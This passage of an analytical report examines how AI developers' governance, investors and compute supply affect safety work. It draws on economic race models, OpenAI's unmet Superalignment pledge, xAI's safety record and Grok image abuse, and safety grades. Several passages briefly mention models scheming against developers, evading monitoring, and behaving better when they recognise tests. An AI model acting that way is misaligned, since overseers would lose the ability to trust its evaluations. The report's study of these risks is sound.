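Ordinary shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may accept lower profits to serve its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law allows them to delay a risky model on those grounds but does not require it.

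Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The trust cannot dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though directors it chose could. The seven co-founders effectively choose the other three directors, because they jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote.

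Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company's founders and employees could together overrule the trust. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gives the example of a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests. If the trust's directors wanted to wait, he says, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trust and remove its control.

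The same kind of alliance between management and staff brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, but at Anthropic the founders would already hold most of the ordinary votes. A single founder could block such an alliance. The danger to the trust therefore comes mainly from insiders. Outside investors would have to put pressure on them by selling shares, which would lower the value of the insiders' own holdings.

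The trust may also be less of a safety watchdog than its reputation suggests. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The board has a separate safety and risk committee. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

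Anthropic warned investors that its structure might lead to decisions that go against its financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also said that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, since shareholders who were warned have less ground to complain later. We therefore can't tell from them how often Anthropic will put its mission ahead of its financial interests.

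Anthropic's public prospectus has 93 pages of risks. The company acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

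### Would shareholders punish a delay?

Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes a decision for safety reasons that hurts its profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to put pressure on the company. Before the IPO, some observers expected this pressure to begin with the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because of Anthropic's duty to the public, and the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said investors would want a large discount if the company's warnings were true.

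Dario Amodei took the opposite view on the first day of trading, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He added that the IPO had improved the company's finances, which would strengthen its resolve.

Anthropic's investors have given it enough cash to survive several months of slower sales, whereas a company close to running out of money would have far less choice about delays. The same investors also made it possible for Anthropic to plan for commitments of around $900 billion. It can withstand a short delay now, but a long one will become more difficult as the payments on those commitments grow.

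Friar said in September that slower releases would not undermine OpenAI's growth, because the world would still have a "massive" amount of intelligence available if development stopped immediately. This is plausible for a delay of some months, since customers are still finding uses for existing models. It is less convincing over several years, or if only OpenAI stopped and its customers could switch to a competitor's better model. Friar also said that return on investment would guide OpenAI's next steps if development had to slow, so she was not promising to accept a large loss for safety.

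In October, OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar said that the company was holding back a next-generation model for more safety and alignment work, and that this did not involve a major shift of compute towards safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. This fits her claim that OpenAI could afford a delay. It also suggests that OpenAI found time easier to give up than compute, although most accounts of the race assume the reverse.

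Investors may also want careful testing out of self-interest. Anthropic warned them that some abilities might become apparent only after a model's release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said that the more immediate question for shareholders was how misbehaving models would affect the companies' ability to grow. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it expects the market to reward safe and reliable systems.

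Share prices so far support both sides. AI shares fell sharply in September after Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development, which suggests that investors expected a general slowdown to reduce profits. Two months later, however, demand for Anthropic's shares allowed it to price them above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day. They rose again when Anthropic announced its pause. Investors may have judged that a six-week delay would cost little and might prevent an expensive accident. If so, their approval is weak evidence of how they would respond to a year-long delay.

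### Releases that investors might have influenced

Five decisions from the year before December 2026 can be examined for signs of investor influence. In each case, the company was raising money, was preparing for a listing or had just completed one.

| Decision | The company's position with investors | Documented reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI orders a "code red" to improve ChatGPT faster, December 2025 | Discussing an IPO | The success of Google's Gemini 3 |
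| Anthropic limits its Claude Mythos model to selected customers, April 2026 | Competing with OpenAI for revenue before a listing | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Showing a draft prospectus to a small group | The progress of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Reuters |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Listing postponed to 2027 | Poor results in safety tests |
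| Anthropic delays new releases and its next training run, November 2026 | Listed eleven days earlier | Precaution |

There is no documented case of investors hurrying or delaying a model release at either company. A rival's product was the reported cause of the two decisions to speed up, or to release during a call for restraint. The other three decisions went against the interests of anyone who wanted revenue quickly. OpenAI had expected to build GPT-6.1 Astra into both ChatGPT and its coding product, as Rai reports, so it gave up an upgrade to its two main sources of income.

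The "code red" is the clearest evidence of what OpenAI sets aside when it is in a hurry. The company paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and a personal assistant, and moved employees to ChatGPT. The paused projects could all have brought in money, and none was a safety project. But moving staff for several weeks could still take people away from safety work without anyone announcing it.

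Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to interpret. Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI over the summer and was about to ask investors for a record sum, so it had two reasons to want a strong model on sale. Only internal messages about the launch date could show how much each reason mattered, and even those might not, because executives who know what investors want can act on it without being told to.

Public alarm about AI also made the delays of autumn 2026 unusually easy to defend. Anthropic's decision about its next model will be more revealing. The company plans to begin training the model in January, and most of its employees' shares may remain locked up until mid-May. If the model fails a safety test shortly before then, a delay could lower the share price just before employees are free to sell.

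## Models of how compute supply changes spending on safety

Developers raise money mainly to buy compute, so chip prices affect what they can afford. If chips get cheaper, developers can run more safety tests, but they can also train stronger models that need more testing. Economists have tried to work out when the extra safety work keeps up with the extra capability.

### Splitting compute between performance and safety

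*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a competition between developers to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer is more likely to win a prize of fixed size if its system performs better than its rivals' systems. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster, which would cancel the prize and harm every developer.

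The model measures safety in odds. Odds of 9 mean nine chances of avoiding a disaster for every chance of causing one, or 90 percent. Two equations describe what compute buys:

- performance = B × (performance compute)^β
- safety odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B represent how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The three exponents determine how quickly the results grow.

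| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The percentage by which the safety odds rise when safety compute grows by 1 percent |
| β | The percentage by which performance rises when performance compute grows by 1 percent |
| θ | The percentage by which the safety odds fall when performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same |

These percentages are accurate for small changes. The last symbol, θ, measures the trade-off between safety and performance. It can be close to zero or negative if the market rewards only safe products. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unsafe.

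Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and the rule held each time, but they did not prove it mathematically.

If a developer doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, the odds rise when θ is below 1 and fall when it is above 1.

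With θ = 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and doubling all compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.84. Odds of 9 fall to about 7.6, which lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 90 to 88 percent. With θ = 0.5, the exponent is +0.25, and the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19. Odds of 9 then rise to about 10.7, which raises the chance to just over 91 percent.

This calculation gives the intuition but not the full equilibrium, in which developers can also change how they divide their compute when its price changes. Suppose that θ is 1.5, that each of two developers would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and that each starts with a 95 percent chance of not causing one. If the price of compute halves, each developer buys about 2.1 times as much compute for safety and 1.9 times as much for performance. Safety's share of each developer's compute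 rises from 35 to 39 percent, but each developer's chance of not causing a disaster falls slightly, to 94.6 percent.

In this example, developers increase both the amount and the share of compute they devote to safety, yet they become less safe. More chips can therefore lead to more safety work, as the claim about shortage predicts, without making a disaster less likely.

The rule also suggests why a shortage of safety staff matters. If safety work depends mostly on skilled people, extra chips add little to it and α is small. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the dividing line falls from 1 to 0.2, so cheaper compute reduces safety even when the trade-off is mild. Jensen and colleagues leave staff out of the model, partly because developers can adjust more easily to changes in compute prices than to changes in researchers' wages.

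### Subsidies for one developer

Governments and cloud companies can also subsidize compute for one developer. In the model, a small subsidy can reduce safety unless θ is low. The recipient buys more compute for both performance and safety, but its performance grows more than its safety, just as it can when compute becomes cheaper for everyone. If the subsidy helps a weaker developer catch up, it also gives both developers more reason to cut corners on safety.

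A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Once the other developer has almost no chance of winning, the recipient gains little from further performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent. A subsidy that large would create a developer with ample compute and no close rival, and no such developer exists today.

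This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it does not strictly hold if developers value performance for its own sake, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner. Real developers also earn more from better models, as Anthropic told its investors. A dominant company might therefore keep using cheap compute to build stronger models even if no rival could catch it.

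When one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance, which one it is safer to subsidise depends on θ. If the trade-off is weak and either developer could cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the weaker one, because a wide gap would push it to cut corners. If the trade-off is strong, it is safer to subsidise the stronger one, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to win. In one example, where the stronger developer is twice as productive and the recipient pays half the usual price for compute, it is safest to subsidise neither at the highest values of θ.

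This is a reason to be cautious about giving chips to a developer just behind the frontier so that it has enough compute for safety work. The argument is weaker for a university or public institute, because the model only covers developers that are trying to win the prize.

In the model, subsidising the more careful developer is reliably the right choice only if the winner is the only one that can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than it is. If the developers differ only somewhat in how difficult they think safety is, subsidising the more careful one often makes a disaster more likely.

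A developer can also be careful in the sense that it expects a disaster to do more harm. In that case, subsidising its less worried rival is often better. The worried developer will not give up much safety to keep pace, and the rival has less reason to hurry once it is ahead. These results complicate Anthropic's argument that the world is safer if a careful company stays at the frontier. The argument is stronger if Anthropic is much more careful than its competitors.

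### The number of competitors

The effects of extra compute may also depend on how many firms are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

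If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger part of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are racing. Below a critical number, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources lower the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Above that number, firms can expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway, and extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

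Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so even firms that expect to regret joining "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning would help explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions of dollars on development. It also gives firms a selfish reason to support a common rule.

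The critical number applies to the danger of AGI once it exists. Even below that number, extra resources make AGI arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. Resources that make each firm more careful could still leave society worse off if much of the necessary safety work happens outside the firms.

Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. This differs from restricting everyone's compute, which could reduce safety in an industry with few firms, and from giving new developers enough chips to join the race. But the critical number of firms depends on how much they expect to gain from AGI and how dangerous they think it is, so regulators cannot find it by counting companies.

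Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project improves the outcome in some circumstances. Although it adds another developer, it provides a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly can also make its rivals more careful. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint also slows the others, but only modestly.

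UChicago Harris compares the public project to Switzerland's publicly funded AI. A public project would probably need a realistic chance of reaching AGI first to influence private firms in this way. One far behind the frontier might still help researchers but would give the leading companies little reason to slow down.

### Customers or capability research

These models leave out the compute that developers use to serve customers, which could go to safety instead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a lab that needs more compute for safety should take it from customers or from capabilities research.

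The lab initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. As in Gan's model of three labs, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator tries to minimize that chance within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. No stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

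Taking compute from customers for safety work immediately reduces the services they receive but does not delay new models. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay gives the lab more time to learn about safety before each dangerous step, but also keeps it at each level of danger for longer. Under Gan's assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

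However, customers also lose from a delay because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. If they could use those chips immediately, they lose a lot. The table shows how much hazard each source of compute removes per unit of service that customers lose.

| What happens to the freed chips | Compute from customers | Compute from capability research | Better source |
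|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use them all | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends.

When customers give up the compute at a constant rate, safety's share of the lab's compute rises from 5 to about 15 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5 percent about halfway through the gain in capability, the chance falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Early safety work protects the lab for longer, and customers lose less from it because models are weaker and chips are scarcer then. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

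Capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety when customers have to sacrifice more, because they lose more from each additional unit they give up. Gan finds that once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent of customers' services, any further safety compute should come from capability research, even if customers could use all the chips it later frees.

Cutting capability research also causes less delay if it already uses a large share of the lab's compute. Above 64 percent, research is the better source of compute for safety work, however much compute customers can use. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should fund extra safety work by slowing its capability research. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models,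 so the research share could be below 64 percent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, which matches the model's starting point, where the better source depends on how much compute customers can use.

Much also depends on the value of services to customers, which Gan assumes grows with the square root of their quantity. If the value levels off much faster than that, the compute should come from capability research in both rows of the table, and if it levels off much more slowly, the compute should come from services to customers. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services suggest that their value levels off quickly, which favours taking compute from research, but customers may respond differently over a longer period.

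The regulator in this model controls a single lab, and the 12-month limit represents rivals that never react. Racing labs might respond to a larger safety requirement by expanding capability research at their customers' expense, as they do in Gan's model of three labs. A regulator that wants to slow that research may therefore have to limit it directly.

### What researchers would have to measure

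Gan's main calculations assume that a lab's progress on safety depends on the share of its compute given to safety, not the amount. If the lab's compute doubles and the shares stay the same, capability research speeds up by about 41 percent, while safety research progresses at the same rate. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the amount of compute also affects progress on safety. The two assumptions have very different implications for cheap compute, and only evidence about real safety research can show which is right.

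Researchers would need to estimate all three exponents to find out whether θ is greater than α/β. They know most about β, because many experiments have shown that the performance of AI models improves predictably with compute.

As some evidence about α, Jensen and colleagues cite two papers by Anthropic researchers, from 2021 and 2022, to show that results on some safety benchmarks grow with compute according to a power law, the type of equation their model uses. They also cite the second paper's finding that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger. These findings make it plausible that more compute can improve safety. But making a model larger is different from spending more compute on safety work, and a score for harmless answers doesn't measure the odds of avoiding a disaster. The experiments also used models much weaker than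 today's.

The trade-off, θ, may be the hardest of the three to estimate. OpenAI's experience with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that θ was above zero for that model's training, but one example is not enough to tell whether it was 0.2 or 1.5.

Gan lists four things that must be measured to test his predictions: the compute that goes to research, how much compute customers use and how much sits idle, the speed of progress in capabilities, and how much particular safety work reduces the estimated hazard. He urges caution about the first because Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and does not normally assess it by individual task. Its estimate of 6 percent for safety work relied on approximate labels.

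That estimate is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how a developer divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers its estimate for safety conservative and cautions that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

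If several developers regularly published such figures, outsiders could use them to see whether safety's share rises or falls as compute becomes more plentiful, but not whether the developers' models are becoming safer.

Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence. To help estimate α, researchers could apply one safety method to the same model with different amounts of compute and count how often the model still misbehaves. To help estimate θ, they could apply the method with the same amount of compute to models of increasing capability. They would also have to check whether the method made the models more capable. In Gan's tests of what a regulator needs to know in advance, uncertainty about this side effect did far more damage than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

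## Developers with ample compute: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and xAI

The records of OpenAI and xAI suggest that a shortage of chips is not the main obstacle to safety work. Both are among the five developers with the most chips in the world. OpenAI promised a safety team a large amount of compute and, by most accounts, did not deliver it. xAI runs one of the two largest data centres in operation and has some of the worst safety grades in the industry.

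### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a researcher. OpenAI said that such systems could threaten humanity's survival and that it had no solution for controlling them. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

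OpenAI's pledge covered 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though people often remember it as a fifth of all the company's compute. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of the original amount is 2.5 percent of what it has three years later.

OpenAI also never explained how it would count the 20 percent. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that its members did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The promise could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

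### What the team received

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

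The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. On the loosest reading of the pledge, OpenAI could have given the team that little at first and made up the difference later, but it closed the team after ten months.

Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts.

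Other safety researchers left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. His count for the months after he left probably relied on what former colleagues told him.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost influence after Altman returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the boardroom dispute can't be the main explanation.

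Leike's complaint about products fits the claim that competition draws resources away from safety, but Kahn does not identify a launch or a rival as the reason the team did not get its chips. OpenAI's managers may also have lost confidence in the research. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. That could be a sincere scientific judgement, though it also favours the safety work a company needs for its next product.

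OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute even though the company had plenty. More chips for OpenAI would have helped only if executives had allocated some of them to the team.

### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. When US senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, the company said it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". AI safety covers much more than the control of superhuman systems, and it could include tests that OpenAI needed to run anyway.

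In 2026, the commitment still appeared in a record of OpenAI's safety standards kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. ConductAtlas noted that OpenAI's document did not specify how the company measures compute, what period the commitment covers or how anyone could verify it. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time to keep its promise.

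OpenAI's more recent statements do not give the share of its total compute that goes to safety. The roughly 20 percent it estimates for monitoring is the overhead of supervising models and is unrelated to the research pledge. Sarah Friar said only that delaying one model had not required a major shift of compute.

### xAI's safety framework and model documentation

xAI's owner, SpaceX, has enough chips to rent some to Anthropic, so it is hard to blame gaps in xAI's safety work on a lack of computing power.

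In May 2025 xAI postponed a safety framework it had promised, according to Blasting News' *xAI* (2026), an Italian article that draws on other outlets' reporting. In July it launched its Grok 4 model without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. Researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic called the launch reckless, although both companies had faced similar complaints.

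xAI's documentation had improved by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute counted it among five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks. The institute's reviewers still found serious weaknesses. xAI had set danger thresholds but had no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. It provided no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

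xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may do safety work that outsiders cannot see. Publishing a rule about what happens when a model crosses a threshold would take almost no compute, however.

### The Grok images

In December 2025 and January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and of minors. Liberal.gr's *xAI*, which retells reports by TechCrunch and The Verge, puts the number of images at more than a million. The European Union opened a formal investigation under its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation, California sent a cease-and-desist letter, and India issued a formal order. According to Blasting News, all four said xAI had not done enough to prevent the harm.

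Extra chips would probably have made little difference here. A company can filter requests for such images or switch the feature off, and either should need much less compute than generating the images.

Former employees blamed Musk's priorities. One told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said that Musk was trying to make the model less restrained because he saw safety as censorship. Staff also complained that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with its competitors. That last complaint fits the race models in which developers that have fallen behind take more risks, but Musk's views on censorship could have led to the same decisions at a company with no rivals.

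These accounts came from two anonymous people who had left xAI. At least one of them left before a wave of departures in February 2026. At least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced they were leaving after SpaceX said it would buy xAI. Some said they were starting new ventures, and Musk described the changes as a reorganisation to make the company more effective.

In June a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company for unlawful dismissal, saying it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If a court agrees with him, the case would be stronger evidence about how xAI treats internal criticism than the anonymous accounts are.

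In September, Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company's new model came with safety improvements. The Future of Life Institute's July grades do not account for these improvements because it stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

### How independent reviewers graded the developers

The institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives each developer's overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D, and its July grades in two areas.

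| Developer | Among the five with most compute? | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
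| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth in December and seventh in July. xAI may have fallen partly because the institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to the index's current harms category. xAI did slightly better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and on its safety framework, but it finished below them, mainly because of its F for current harms.

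The grades for risk assessment offer some support for the claim about compute shortage. All five developers with ample compute got better grades than any of the other four. But the grades cover outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, as well as tests that use a lot of compute, so a developer can get a poor grade because it is secretive or has not paid for outside help.

These grades are judgements by people worried about AI, at an institute that campaigns on the issue. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel, which set the grades independently, also criticised the leading companies, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. It gave no company better than a C+ overall.

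### Anthropic's stronger record

Anthropic, which also has ample compute, led five of the six areas. Reviewers praised its relatively detailed framework, its openness about how its models should behave, and its tests of whether they could do research autonomously or scheme against their developers. OpenAI led the sixth area, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. A company can therefore break a promise to one safety team and still test its products more thoroughly than most competitors.

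Anthropic's November delay led it to move dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other employees following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Together they are at least 2 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller experiments continued during the delay, so Anthropic did not give up all six weeks of progress.

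These figures come from Dario Amodei and describe effort more than results. Still, the extra safety work came from moving staff and delaying a training run, and it required no new chips.

Anthropic and xAI both have plenty of compute and close rivals, so the difference between their safety records probably has more to do with how seriously their leaders take the dangers of AI. Competition may still reduce safety work at both companies, but it cannot easily explain why one does so much more than the other.

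### Published figures for safety spending

Few developers publish anything about how much they spend on safety. The available figures measure different things, and some are not measurements at all.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years | A public promise |
| 1 to 2 percent | Compute that OpenAI gave to Superalignment | The New Yorker's investigation |
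| About 6 percent | Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026 | Approximate labels in company data |
| Roughly 20 percent | Cost of monitoring at OpenAI, relative to the compute being monitored | The company's estimate |
| 5 percent | Safety's share of all compute at an imaginary lab | Gan's assumption |
| About 30 people, falling to 16 | OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence in 2024 | A former employee's estimate |

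The table's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic devotes three to six times as much of its compute to safety as OpenAI does. OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent covers a single team that closed in 2024, while Anthropic's 6 percent covers all the safety work it could identify within its research. Anthropic's figure is also a share of research compute alone, and would be less than 4 percent of its total compute if research takes about 60 percent of the total, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 suggest.

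All of the measured shares are well below what some researchers want. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Developers could choose to publish more of this information. They have recently begun to disclose training figures that they used to keep secret.

### How much compute research needs

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

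A training run of 10^26 operations is small for a leading developer. At the end of 2025, xAI had chips equivalent to about 615,000 Nvidia H100s. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, those chips could complete the run in about five days. A developer with 20,000 H100s would need nearly five months, and would also have to match Anthropic's methods to get as good a model.

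*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the total includes the later stages of training. But Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, notes that Anthropic said only "most" of its models, so its largest ones may have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company thinks it trains more efficiently than most developers. Its competitors may therefore need more compute for similar results.

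Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed using pretraining loss to help set common limits on development. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text afterwards. Kaplan compared the loss with a capability index that combines the results of many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

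| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Most of that gain must have come from later training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan therefore prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests after training and checks on whether models can evade monitoring.

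Compute still matters, because the later training also uses chips. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining on a large computer as the source of a model's abilities and later training as a way of bringing them out. The two companies agree that both stages matter but disagree about which is the better measure of progress.

A shortage of chips may slow research more by limiting experiments than by limiting the training of finished models. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's faster progress. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that compute for experiments still played a large part. He estimates that AI itself contributed less than half of the speed-up, while METR estimated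 80 percent.

In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the compute for experiments with the same labour speeds up progress by about 37 percent. If safety research followed the same equation, a team with ten times as much compute and the same staff would work about 2.8 times as fast. By that estimate, OpenAI's refusals could have slowed Superalignment's progress a great deal, but nobody has shown that the equation applies to safety research.

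Compute might also affect safety through model size. In Anthropic's recent automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, its larger models did better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. OpenAI saw the opposite with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may disappear when they don't think they are being tested.

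## Chinese developers under US chip controls

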